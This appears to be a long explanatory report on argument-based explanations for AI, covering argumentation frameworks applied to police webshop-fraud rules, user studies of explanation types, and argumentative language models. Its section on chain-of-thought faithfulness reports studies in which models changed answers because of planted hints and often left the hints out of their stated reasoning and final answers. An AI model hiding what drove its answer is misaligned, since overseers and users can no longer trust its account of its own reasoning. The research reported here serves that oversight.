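An argument can attack another by contradicting its conclusion or one of the facts it starts from, or by showing that a rule it uses does not apply. An attack on one step is also an attack on everything built on that step, so B2 attacks both the investigation (B1) and the finding of fraud (B4), which depends on the investigation. B5 attacks only B4. Likewise, the reply B3 attacks the withdrawal (A2) and the exception built on it (B2), and the reply B6 attacks the registration (A4) and the exception built on it (B5). A2 also attacks B3, and A4 attacks B6, because the arguments in each pair contradict each other, making nine attacks in total.

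Nothing attacks A1, A3, A5 or A6, and these four make up the grounded extension. Everything else depends on two ties, one over whether the complaint stands and the other over whether the address is on the register. Each tie can be resolved in two ways, so there are four preferred extensions.

| | Address on the register | Address not on the register |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaint withdrawn** | no investigation, no finding of fraud | no investigation, no finding of fraud |
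| **Complaint stands** | investigation, no finding of fraud | investigation and finding of fraud |

The finding of fraud belongs to only one of the four. A skeptical reasoner rejects it, while a credulous one accepts it.

The graph leaves the question open, although the rules in plain language seem to settle it. They make an exception for withdrawn complaints unless the police know the owner, and the police do know the owner. The graph differs because Borg and Bex do not rank the arguments, to keep the formalism simple. If the replies took priority over the facts they contradict, A2 would no longer attack B3 and A4 would no longer attack B6. Removing these two arrows out of nine would leave a single preferred extension containing the finding of fraud, so the fraud would be definite rather than possible. Whoever decides on priorities therefore has a large influence on the result. Other frameworks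 settle ties by giving the arguments numerical strengths.

### Three explanations from one graph

An extension contains all the arguments that hold together, including ones irrelevant to the question, so an explanation should select the relevant ones. Borg and Bex explain an argument in an extension by selecting the members that defend it, either directly or by defending one of its defenders. In the extension with the finding of fraud, these are B3, that the complainant cannot withdraw the complaint, and B6, that the address is not on the register. The method can also trace these arguments back to facts. The explanation is then that the shop is fraudulent because the police know the owner and the registration recently ended.

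This explanation is strange to someone who hasn't seen the rules. It omits the complaint and the suspicious address, which are the actual grounds for suspecting fraud, and gives only the replies to objections, because the definition includes only the argument's defenders. Borg and Bex prove that the explanation is empty whenever nothing attacks the argument. A useful display would therefore have to show the argument's own grounds alongside its defenders. The later, more general framework in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) allows this, because its explanations can also contain the evidence that supports a claim.

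The method explains why an argument is missing from an extension by collecting the argument's direct and indirect attackers that the extension does not counter. The finding of fraud is missing from three extensions, and its uncountered attackers across all three are A2, B2, A4 and B5. In terms of facts, the finding is not certain because the complainant withdrew the complaint and the address is on the register.

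A contrastive explanation compares the finding with an alternative, which Miller calls the foil. It keeps only what the other two explanations have in common:

Contrast(fact, foil) = Acceptance(fact) ∩ Non-acceptance(foil)

For example, an analyst may wonder why the shop counts as fraudulent even though the complainant has withdrawn the complaint. The foil is B2, the exception for withdrawn complaints. The explanation for the finding of fraud is {B3, B6}, and the explanation for why B2 fails is {B3}. Both contain B3, so the answer is that the police know the owner. The answer leaves out B6, the end of the registration, because it has no bearing on that question. Analysts can use the same graph to answer several such questions.

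| Question | Facts in the answer |
|---|---|
| Why is the shop fraudulent? | The police know the owner, and the registration recently ended. |
| Why is that not certain? | The complainant withdrew the complaint, and the address is on the register. |
| Why is it fraudulent, despite the withdrawn complaint? | The police know the owner. |
| Why is it fraudulent, despite the registration? | The registration recently ended. |
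| Why does the exception for withdrawn complaints apply, so that the shop is not fraudulent? | The complainant withdrew the complaint. |

The finding passes the credulous test but fails the skeptical one, so the first two questions both have answers. Software that gave only the first answer would make the case look stronger than it is. The software should also show the user which test it applied. Passing the credulous test may be enough to put a shop on an officer's list for checking, but it would be a poor basis for taking the shop offline.

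If the user names no foil, the system can take one from the graph, which records which arguments conflict. Borg and Bex propose using all the direct attackers as foils. For the fraud finding, these are the two exceptions, B2 and B5. The resulting explanation, {B3, B6}, is the same as the ordinary one, so the reader has just as much to read here. The advantage of contrast comes when the user specifies what puzzles her.

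The graph also lacks the foil that a shop owner is most likely to have in mind, which is that the shop is honest. None of the twelve arguments concludes this. The owner can show that an exception applies, but that only blocks the finding of fraud and isn't evidence of honesty.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Real cases can involve many more arguments, and people prefer short explanations. We can shorten an explanation by looking for the smallest set of defenders in any extension, or by identifying which reasons are necessary and which are sufficient. In *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020), a set of arguments is sufficient for a conclusion if it is conflict-free, is relevant to the conclusion and defends the conclusion against all attackers. An argument is necessary if no admissible set contains the conclusion without it.

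In the webshop example, B3 and B6 are together sufficient for the finding of fraud, and each is necessary, so the explanation can't leave out either. But suppose the police add another reply to the withdrawal, B7, that somebody other than the complainant sent it. B7 attacks the same arguments as B3. Every preferred extension with the finding of fraud now contains B3, B6 and B7, and even the smallest set of defenders in any of them has three members. Since either B3 or B7 is enough to deal with the withdrawal, {B3, B6} and {B7, B6} are each sufficient, and only B6 is necessary. The explanation shrinks from three arguments to two if it gives a sufficient set, and to one if it gives only the necessary arguments. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* makes the general point that such explanations can be strictly smaller than minimal ones.

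The same distinction applies to explanations of why a finding does not hold. The full explanation of why fraud is not certain contains four arguments. Either exception, B2 or B5, is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. But if both exceptions rested on the same document, that document would be necessary even though neither exception is. The 2024 paper makes this point about premises that several arguments share.

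Necessary and sufficient reasons have different uses for a person who wants to challenge a decision. The owner of the shop needs to know the necessary reasons for the finding, because refuting any one of them defeats it. A complainant who wants the police to act has to refute every sufficient reason for not finding fraud. If the system gives her only one, such as the withdrawn complaint, she may prove that she never withdrew it and then learn that the address is on the register. The full list would have served her better than the shortest explanation, which wasted her time.

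### Do people choose the same arguments?

These definitions draw on what psychologists and philosophers have found about human explanation, but people might still select different arguments. To test this, Scheffers (2023), in *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, asked 127 participants to read scenarios and explain a conclusion, then compared their explanations with those that two formal definitions of relevance produce. The explanations mostly agreed. Participants preferred small explanations made up of direct defenders, which are arguments that attack an attacker of the conclusion. Scheffers warns that the difficulty of the task may have affected the results.

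In the webshop example, both B3 and B6 are direct defenders, so the formal explanation has the form that the participants liked. It can differ from that form when a defender itself needs defending. Suppose the owner replied that the police had confused him with someone with the same name, and the police answered with a copy of his passport. The formal explanation would include the passport, because without it the owner's reply would stand. An explanation with only direct defenders would be shorter because it leaves out the passport, but the owner would see at once that it ignores his objection.

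*Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* (2024) used a similar task, in which participants selected arguments from an argumentation framework to explain another argument. The study compared their selections with two definitions, related admissibility and directly related admissibility, which both require a path of attacks between the arguments in an explanation. It found both definitions cognitively plausible. Because the task and the definitions are so close to those in the thesis, this result adds only a little independent support. Bex also helped develop the theory and supervised the thesis, so a test by researchers with no stake in the definitions would help.

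*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* gives more reason for doubt. Participants in its experiments had difficulty with simple reinstatement, the principle that an argument becomes acceptable again when something defeats its attacker. The researchers suspect that people's intuitive idea of defence differs significantly from the researchers' own. Performance also depended on the instructions and on how the graphs looked. All the explanations above rely on defence, so someone who learns that the complainant withdrew the complaint, and then that the withdrawal doesn't count, may remain more doubtful about the fraud than the graph justifies.

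All these studies concern how people select or judge arguments. None of them compared how police officers classify webshops with and without the explanations, so they do not show whether the explanations improve decisions. Other experiments have examined whether citizens trust the system more when it gives reasons.

### Disputing a fact

The method's main advantage is that its explanations are faithful to the reasoning by construction, because they use the same arguments that determined the conclusion. LIME, by contrast, only approximates a model from outside. An argument-based explanation still leaves things out, as the missing complaint and suspicious address show.

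The graph also shows exceptions. The police's knowledge of the owner matters only because it cancels the effect of withdrawing the complaint, and is not itself evidence of fraud. A heat map or a list of influential features cannot show this relationship.

Above all, a person can dispute one fact and see the effect. The table shows how the webshop's graph changes when one of the six facts is false and the system removes every argument that depends on it.

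| Fact that turns out to be false | Preferred extensions | With the finding of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| The complainant withdrew the complaint. | 2 | 1 |
| The address is on the register. | 2 | 1 |
| Both of the above | 1 | 1 |
| The police know the owner. | 2 | 0 |
| The registration recently ended. | 2 | 0 |
| Someone filed a complaint. | 4 | 0 |
| The address looks suspicious. | 4 | 0 |

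The owner can defeat the finding completely by refuting any one of four facts. The acceptance explanation mentions only two of them, the police's knowledge of the owner and the end of the registration. If he received only that explanation, he might not think to point out that the complaint was about another shop. The table is more useful for contesting a decision than any of the shorter explanations, and a computer can produce it from the same graph.

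### What the method cannot fix

The method requires someone to write the rules, which is feasible for webshop fraud because the police can state a limited number of criteria. Writing rules for classifying photographs of moles would be much harder, because dermatologists cannot reduce everything they see to rules. The method also depends on turning a citizen's account into facts correctly. If the software misreads a message and records that she withdrew her complaint, the arguments will follow correctly from a false premise. She can only catch the mistake if the explanation shows her that premise.

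The number of preferred extensions also doubles with each independent tie, so two ties gave four and ten would give 1,024. Borg and Bex say that finding the extensions is the main computational bottleneck. Once they are known, a simple search can produce the explanations efficiently. For a human reader, the number of arguments and their order are likely to become problems before computation does. A plain set does not show which argument depends on which. In a chapter of the handbook that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues edited, Lars Bengel proposes presenting an extension as a sequence in which each step resolves one conflict. For the webshop, such a sequence would first establish that the complaint stands and that the address is not on the register, in either order, and only then that the shop is fraudulent.

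An explanation can be faithful to the system's reasoning even when the rule it describes is bad. In the example, the complainant cannot withdraw a complaint if the police know the shop's owner. But the police may know the owner because she once reported a burglary. The explanation would correctly state that their knowledge of her blocked the withdrawal, and nothing in the graph would mark this as unfair. A reader might notice the unfairness, which would not be possible if the rule were buried in a neural network, but she would then have to persuade the police to change the rule. Disputing the facts would not help, because the police do know the owner.

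The police have an understandable reason to keep their criteria confidential, since fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. But an owner who sees only the arguments in her own case cannot check whether the rules contain an exception that should have applied to her, or lack one they should have. Someone outside the police, such as a court or an independent auditor, would need to see all the rules to check this.

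## Experiments that compare argument-based explanations with other kinds

The webshop example shows that software can explain a conclusion faithfully with arguments that a person can dispute, but not whether people do better with arguments than with a heat map, a counterfactual or a few similar cases. A few researchers have shown argument-based explanations to people, among them Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020), who use arguments to describe the inner workings of neural networks. Only two experiments, from 2018 and 2022, appear to have compared such explanations directly with another kind, and both relied on questionnaires. There seems to be no such comparison from 2025 or 2026. The closest from those years is the epilepsy study of 2025, but all three of its texts were short arguments.

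Most researchers have concentrated on feature attribution rather than argument-based explanations. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* (2025) notes this for tasks with a right answer, such as predicting whether someone will repay a loan, and reports inconclusive evidence that feature attribution makes people more accurate. Experiments therefore have no alternative with a well-established benefit to compare arguments against.

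### Arguments for and against a camera

The 2018 experiment used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument. In this model, a claim rests on grounds, the facts in its favour. A warrant is the general rule that leads from the grounds to the claim, and backing is support for the warrant. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim fails. Suppose an online shop recommends a camera because it takes ten pictures a second. The claim is that the camera suits this customer, the grounds are its speed, and the warrant is that fast cameras are good for sports photography. A rebuttal might be that the camera is too heavy to carry all day. The Dutch police's rules have a similar form, with the rule as the warrant and its exception as the rebuttal.

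Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler, in *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, asked 60 university students to choose from five recommended digital cameras in each of two scenarios with different requirements. All of them saw the same five cameras, because the website was a mock-up with no working recommender. Only the explanations differed, and 20 students saw each of the three kinds. The baseline explanation was that web users had rated these cameras highly. The personalised one was that the cameras had features the student liked, and that people with similar tastes had rated them well. The argumentative version added points for and against each camera, its suitability for different styles of photography, and ratings and reviews by professional and amateur photographers.

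Afterwards the students rated the system on twelve scales from 1 to 5. These are the average scores on six of them.

| | Baseline | Personalised | Argumentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | 2.87 | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| Sufficiency of the information | 3.50 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Intention to use the system | 2.55 | 3.13 | 3.56 |
| Overall satisfaction | 3.30 | 3.60 | 4.15 |
| Confidence and trust | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
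| Ease of use | 3.90 | 4.45 | 4.15 |

The argumentative version scored significantly higher than the baseline on the first four scales in the table. The differences in trust, ease of use and the six scales left out here were not significant. With twelve scales, one or two differences can look significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, which only the results for explanation quality and intention to use meet.

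The comparison with the personalised explanation matters more, since almost any explanation might beat "other people rated it highly". In the main analysis, the argumentative and personalised versions did not differ significantly on any scale. The argumentative version also contained reviews and technical context that the others lacked. Students may have liked this additional information rather than the arguments, and it probably explains why they considered the information more sufficient.

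The paper reports only the ratings. The scenarios specified what the camera had to do, so the researchers could also have checked whether students who were given arguments chose more suitable cameras.

### Do arguments help only intuitive thinkers?

Before the task, the students completed a 40-item questionnaire about how much they relied on analysis and on intuition. Naveed and colleagues conclude that argumentative explanations help only intuitive thinkers, because rational thinkers make their own decisions regardless of the explanation they get.

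The statistics are too weak to support this. The analysis treated each distinct intuition score as a separate group, 35 in all, instead of as a point on one scale. It estimated about 50 quantities from 60 students, which left only nine degrees of freedom for measuring random variation. With so many parameters, the peculiarities of a few students can easily look like a general pattern.

The claim about rational thinkers also has a logical problem. The researchers tested whether the effect of the explanations depended on a student's rationality score and found no significant dependence. If the effect is the same at every level of rationality, rational students benefit as much as anyone else. The questionnaire also measures analysis and intuition separately, so the same student can score high on both. This result is therefore not a good reason for designers to withhold arguments from analytical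 users.

### Is it the argument or the length?

A later study from the same university, *Effects of Argumentative Explanation Types on the Perception of Review-Based Recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra, Donkers and Ziegler, 2020), gives some evidence on whether people simply like longer explanations. In it, 152 online participants saw five hotels for an imaginary business trip. All the explanations followed an argument scheme. One kind reported the percentage of reviewers who praised or criticised each aspect of the hotel, another summarised the reviews in words, and a third quoted one helpful review. Each kind had a brief version and a detailed one, which might mention the bathroom as well as general cleanliness.

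Participants preferred the percentages to the verbal summaries, but the level of detail had no significant overall effect. This makes it less likely that the students in the camera study were responding to length alone. They may still have been responding to the content, since the percentages added information that the summaries lacked.

The hotel templates also show that an argument can have the right form but little substance. For hotels that some reviewers had complained about, the researchers had written a reply in advance, saying that the complaints seemed to concern isolated incidents or very high expectations. Nothing in the explanation supported this reply. A traveller who reads an objection followed by an answer may feel that someone has weighed the matter, although nobody had. This would raise the template's score in an experiment that measures satisfaction, so researchers also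 need to check whether the replies are true.

### An argument graph against a decision tree

The explanations in the camera and hotel studies were written by hand. In *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method for the Automatic Formation*, Vilone and Longo instead extract an argument graph from a trained neural network. They compare it with a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. Researchers usually consider such trees easy to understand.

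The method sorts the data by the class the network predicts, then looks for clusters of similar cases within each class. Each cluster becomes a rule that gives the lowest and highest value of every relevant feature. For instance, one rule might be that credit card clients with a limit under 50,000 will default, and another that clients aged 40 to 60 will not. (The real rules have ranges for more features.) These two rules conflict over clients aged 40 to 60 with a limit under 50,000.

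To settle such a conflict, the method counts what the network predicts for the cases that both rules cover:

w(A, B) = (cases covered by A and B that the network puts in A's class) / (all cases covered by A and B)

Here w(A, B) is the strength of A's attack on B. If the network predicts default for 30 of the 50 clients that both rules cover and no default for the other 20, the default rule attacks with a strength of 0.6 and the age rule with 0.4. Only attacks of at least 0.55 count, so the default rule defeats the age rule. If the split were 21 to 20, neither attack would count. When a broader rule with a different conclusion covers every case that a narrower rule covers, the method treats the narrower rule as an exception, like the withdrawn complaint in the webshop rules.

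Vilone and Longo built argument graphs that imitate a network's conclusions, whereas in the police system the arguments themselves determine the conclusion. They compared the graphs with decision trees on five public datasets, including one for matching pages of a twelfth-century Bible to its twelve copyists. They used eight computed measures, such as the number and length of the rules. The graphs usually needed fewer rules than the trees but reproduced the network's outputs less accurately, which makes their brevity less useful.

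The two researchers also tested the approach on people in 2022. One group used an argument graph and another used a decision tree, and both answered a questionnaire about how well their format explained the model. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. This is a respectable result for a new format compared with a familiar one, but it doesn't show that arguments are better. It also doesn't prove that the two are equally good, because a small experiment can miss a real difference.

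### Everyday argumentative explanations

*Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI* (van Lente, 2022), a master's thesis supervised by Borg and Bex at Utrecht University, tries to produce explanations that meet Miller's criteria for everyday explanations by being contrastive, selective and adapted to the listener. Van Lente objects that existing argument-based methods often produce explanations with far too much information. An explanation by the method of Albini and colleagues can contain millions of causes, while people can handle about seven pieces of information at once.

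The thesis presents EVAX, a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It builds an argument from each combination of a feature and a class. The argument's strength is the share of training cases with the feature that belong to the class. For a new case, EVAX selects the strongest relevant arguments, 20 by default. An argument attacks another if it has a different conclusion and is at least as strong. EVAX then finds the grounded extension and takes its conclusion as the prediction.

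Suppose 95% of foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous, and 60% of brown ones are edible. For a foul-smelling brown mushroom, EVAX can display a short dispute. The opponent points out that the mushroom is brown, which suggests it is edible. The proponent replies that it smells foul, which suggests it is poisonous. The user can choose how many turns to read, or ask for just one argument based on an unusual feature.

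Van Lente tested EVAX on four datasets with four types of model. It gave the same answer as the model in 95% of cases on average, ranging from 86% to 100%. Some of this agreement may have been easy to achieve. One dataset asks whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and about three quarters of the people in it don't. The models were right 72% to 78% of the time on this dataset, little better than always answering "no", and two methods that nearly always answer "no" will usually agree.

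Under this definition of attack, nothing attacks the strongest argument unless there is a tie, and that argument defeats every argument for another class. EVAX's prediction is therefore always the conclusion of the single strongest argument. In every test in the thesis, one argument was enough to keep the same prediction. The rest of the dispute gives the reader context, but the reply never rescues the conclusion from an objection that would otherwise have succeeded, so the format can look like a debate even though one feature decides the result. In the webshop example, by contrast, the fraud finding depends on two replies that do rescue it from such objections.

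The evaluation had no human participants, and van Lente calls for a user study. The method's agreement with the models can't show whether readers would understand the disputes, let alone whether the disputes would lead to better decisions.

### Eight ways for a robot to give advice

Researchers have run larger comparisons of explanations that don't use arguments. Silva, Schrum and colleagues at Georgia Tech recruited 286 people online for *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as what an imaginary person would probably do next. A virtual robot suggested an answer to each question. Its suggestions were wrong for five of the 14 main questions, and participants learned the correct answer each time.

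One of the eight groups saw no explanation, and each of the other seven saw a different kind. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. Participants then gave 30 ratings of how well they had understood the robot's reasoning and could use its explanations, which add up to a score between 30 and 210. They also answered a separate questionnaire on trust.

| Explanation | Average explainability score | Average trust score |
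|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Scores for every feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Sentence giving the share of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Participants rated the probabilities significantly lower than all six other kinds of explanation. Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, accuracy, time taken, or how often they followed correct or incorrect suggestions. Each group had only about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. The instructions also presented a different robot for every question, which may have kept participants from forming an opinion of any one robot.

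Across all groups, people who gave higher explainability scores also tended to trust the robots more (a rank correlation of 0.56) and to get slightly more answers right (0.15). Silva and colleagues take the second correlation as a sign that explainability improves performance. However, the experiment assigned explanations at random, and which explanation people received had no significant effect on their accuracy. The correlation may instead reflect differences between people. Careful readers, for instance, may both understand an explanation better and answer more questions correctly.

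How an explanation is presented also matters for future tests of arguments. The researchers gave one group a table of probabilities and another a sentence about how many experts had chosen each answer. Both consisted mainly of percentages, yet the sentence scored 21 points higher. The higher score may be due to the mention of experts, the use of a sentence, or both. If a study compares an argument in prose with an attribution in a chart, people may prefer the argument only because it is in prose.

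### Picking mushrooms with an AI

In the mushroom experiments, by contrast, the type of explanation did affect decisions. A team of psychologists and computer scientists in Linz, Austria, chose mushroom picking because it is popular there and a mistake can be fatal. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes how they trained an image classifier and left it weak enough to make real mistakes. Participants saw photographs of mushrooms in an imaginary app called Forestly, along with the most likely species and their probabilities. They then judged whether each mushroom was edible and said whether they would pick it.

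In the first experiment, 410 online participants received a general introduction to how the AI worked, explanations of its individual predictions, both, or neither. The explanations of individual predictions led to significantly more correct decisions, while the general introduction had no significant effect. The team found a benefit again in a second experiment, in which 328 visitors to an art festival searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms. But the app combined two kinds of explanation, a heat map and the most similar known picture of each predicted species, so neither experiment could show which one had helped.

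*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation separately in a mushroom-classification experiment with 501 participants. The explanations showed heat maps, similar examples, or visual concepts that parts of the network had learned to detect. Similar examples improved decisions most. The effects varied from mushroom to mushroom, and explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one.

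A similar picture probably works as evidence that people can check. If the app identifies a mushroom as a parasol, which is edible, and the nearest known parasol looks quite different, the user has a reason to doubt the app. The heat map may highlight the cap whether or not the label is right. But checking a similar picture depends on what people can see. In another image experiment, people judged whether a classifier's label was right, with or without three similar pictures. The pictures raised their accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1% for a wide range of objects and animals. For dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, accuracy was 57.2% with the pictures and 61.7% without them.

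These results give the best indirect case for argument-based explanations. An argument-based system is designed to look for objections, which give people reasons to doubt its output, whereas a similar picture raises doubt only if it happens to look wrong. But an objection to a correct output gives people a reason to reject it. Showing objections improves decisions only if people find them more convincing when the system is wrong than when it is right. None of the studies of argument-based explanations described here measured whether they do.

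### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods, including three uses of arguments that are easily confused. Designers can attach arguments to a recommendation, as in the camera study. A computer can extract arguments from a model that does not use them. Or the system can use arguments to reach its conclusion.

| Method | What the user learns | What it leaves out | Does it show objections? | Can the user contest the result? | Evidence from people |
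|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs mattered most | How the inputs work together | Only as inputs that count against the output | She can dispute an input but can't see what would follow | Clinicians often like it, with small or no effects on their decisions |
| Counterfactual | A change that would alter the output | The reasons for the actual output | No | Yes, if the input in question is wrong or she can change it | Highest ratings in Silva and colleagues, without better decisions |
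| Similar examples | How comparable cases turned out | Why the model considers them similar | Only if an example looks unlike the case | She can point out a relevant difference | Most improvement in decisions in Humer and colleagues |
| Decision tree | The tests that lead to the output | Why those are the right tests | No | She can dispute a test result and follow the other branch | Ratings similar to those of an argument graph |
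| Probabilities | How likely each answer is | All the reasons | Only as rival answers | No, because there is no reason to dispute | Lowest ratings in Silva and colleagues, without worse decisions |
| Plain-language rationale | Reasons in ordinary words | Possibly what really produced the output | Seldom | She can dispute reasons that may not be the real ones | Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning, partly because the advice was better |
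| Arguments attached to a recommendation | Points for and against it | What produced the recommendation | Yes | She can dispute a point, but the recommendation stays | Higher ratings than a minimal explanation in Naveed and colleagues |
| Arguments extracted from a model | Rules and exceptions that imitate the model | Whatever the imitation gets wrong | Yes | She can dispute the graph, but this doesn't change the model | Ratings similar to those of a decision tree |
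| Arguments that produce the conclusion | The reasons, objections and replies that decided the case | Anything the rules don't mention | Yes | Yes, because refuting a fact can change the conclusion | No direct comparison with another kind |

Argument-based explanations have the strongest claim to making AI decisions contestable, but the least evidence from studies with people. This is partly because the logicians and computer scientists who developed argumentation frameworks tend to evaluate a method by proving theorems or measuring its agreement with a model.

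### Why the results do not add up

These studies have too little in common to combine into one ranking. Choosing a camera is partly a matter of taste, while whether a mushroom is edible is a matter of fact. Participants could often ignore the robot's advice because its questions required only common sense, but few people can identify a rare mushroom without help. An explanation can help more when people know enough to check it but not enough to do without it.

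The experiments also compared arguments with different alternatives. Naveed and colleagues used two short positive messages, and the 2022 experiment used a decision tree. Nobody has tested arguments against similar examples, which helped most in the mushroom experiment, or against the counterfactuals that the robot's users rated highest. Arguments beat a weak baseline in a different study, but that doesn't show they would beat counterfactuals.

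Like the epilepsy study, both direct comparisons measured only opinions. In the Georgia Tech study, ratings of the best and worst explanations differed by 32 points, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

Naveed, Silva and their colleagues wrote their explanations by hand, whereas the mushroom explanations came from a working classifier. An author who knows the right answer may unintentionally write a better objection when the system is wrong. A real system doesn't have the right answer to work from, so handwritten explanations can make results look too favourable.

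### How to test the argument structure itself

Researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier for doctors, with the same facts as a plain list or as an argument, to webshop fraud. They could take closed cases in which the truth is known and run software on them that is sometimes wrong. Participants would see its conclusion and decide whether to accept it. The researchers would assign them at random to one of four explanations:

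| | Facts in random order | Facts connected as an argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Supporting facts only** | The address looks suspicious. Someone filed a complaint. | Someone filed a complaint, so the police investigated, and the suspicious address then pointed to fraud. |
| **Supporting and opposing facts** | The same, plus: The police know the owner. The complainant withdrew the complaint. | The same, plus: The complainant withdrew the complaint, but this has no effect because the police know the owner. |

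The difference between the columns is the effect of the structure, and the difference between the rows is the effect of the additional facts. The camera study changed both at once. The unconnected version would need added neutral wording to match the length of the connected one, and all four explanations should appear in the same typeface and layout. A fifth group should see only the conclusion, because even the best explanation might be no better than none.

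Structure can only help people who don't already know how the facts relate. A newcomer may take the fact that the police know the owner as a sign of guilt, while an officer who knows the rules will see that this fact only cancels the withdrawal. The experiment should therefore include both newcomers and officers, and record each group's agreement with correct conclusions and its error recovery. If the arguments raise both measures, they help people tell good advice from bad, but if they raise agreement and lower error recovery, they are merely persuasive.

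Such a test requires more people than the earlier studies had. Suppose the unconnected facts lead people to correct 30% of the system's errors, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of decisions in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

These decisions must concern wrong conclusions, since only those can show error recovery. If each person judges five of them, as in the Georgia Tech study, that person's answers will resemble one another and carry less information than answers from five different people. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 635, or 127 people, on each side of the comparison. Each side combines two of the four groups, so the experiment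 would need about 254 people in total. Testing whether structure matters more when there are objections to answer would require roughly four times as many people for an effect of the same size. The researchers should also use many different cases, since the mushroom experiment showed that an explanation can help with one case and not with the next.

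## Language models whose answers are computed from arguments

The police software can only build arguments from rules that people have written for it, which limits it to narrow tasks such as webshop fraud. Language models can write arguments about almost anything. They can also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text may not explain the answer, because it may leave out what the answer depended on.

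### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes that option is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

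*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether two models mention hints that change their answers. Young summarises the results in *Lie to Me* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed account can still be incomplete. When further training made a model exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

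Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models mentioned the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for a supposedly leaked answer key to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same option before.

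These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's version, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. When the same runs were judged by a second automatic method, the overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7%. But even the best model sometimes did not mention a hint that had changed its answer.

Users often see only the final answer, which is less likely than the chain of thought to mention the hint. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suspects that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short, but in both cases the user isn't told about the hint.

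Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three models trained to reason at length described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models' stated reasoning can be unfaithful even on ordinary prompts without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time.

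In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of a model's behaviour by editing real prompts. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The variable names had misled it, because when the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the code only once in 30 attempts. With reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help an AI predict the effect of an edit any better than it could from the text alone.

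### Letting the arguments decide

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, propose a way round this problem. The language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a formula computes the answer from them. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It may decline if it finds no convincing argument.
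2. If the user wants more depth, the model writes an argument for and an argument against each of those two, which makes six in total.
3. In a separate request for each argument, the model states how compelling it is, from 0% to 100%. This is the argument's base score. The claim also gets a base score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence that the claim is true.
4. The formula combines the scores from the bottom up. If the claim ends above 0.5, the answer is "true", and otherwise it is "false".

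The result is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework:

QBAF = ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩

A is the set of arguments and R⁻ the set of attacks, as in a Dung framework, and the claim is one of the arguments. R⁺ is the set of pairs in which one argument supports another, and the function τ gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. In this method the graph is always a tree with the claim at its root, so every other argument attacks or supports exactly one argument, and there are no cycles.

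The webshop graph had attacks but no scores, and two ties left the question of fraud undecided. Scores can break such ties. Each argument gets a final strength between 0 and 1, which depends on its base score and on the strengths of the arguments that attack or support it.

### The DF-QuAD rule

Freedman and colleagues compute the strengths with a rule from 2016 called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It first combines the strengths of all the attackers of an argument into one number, and does the same for its supporters:

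F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

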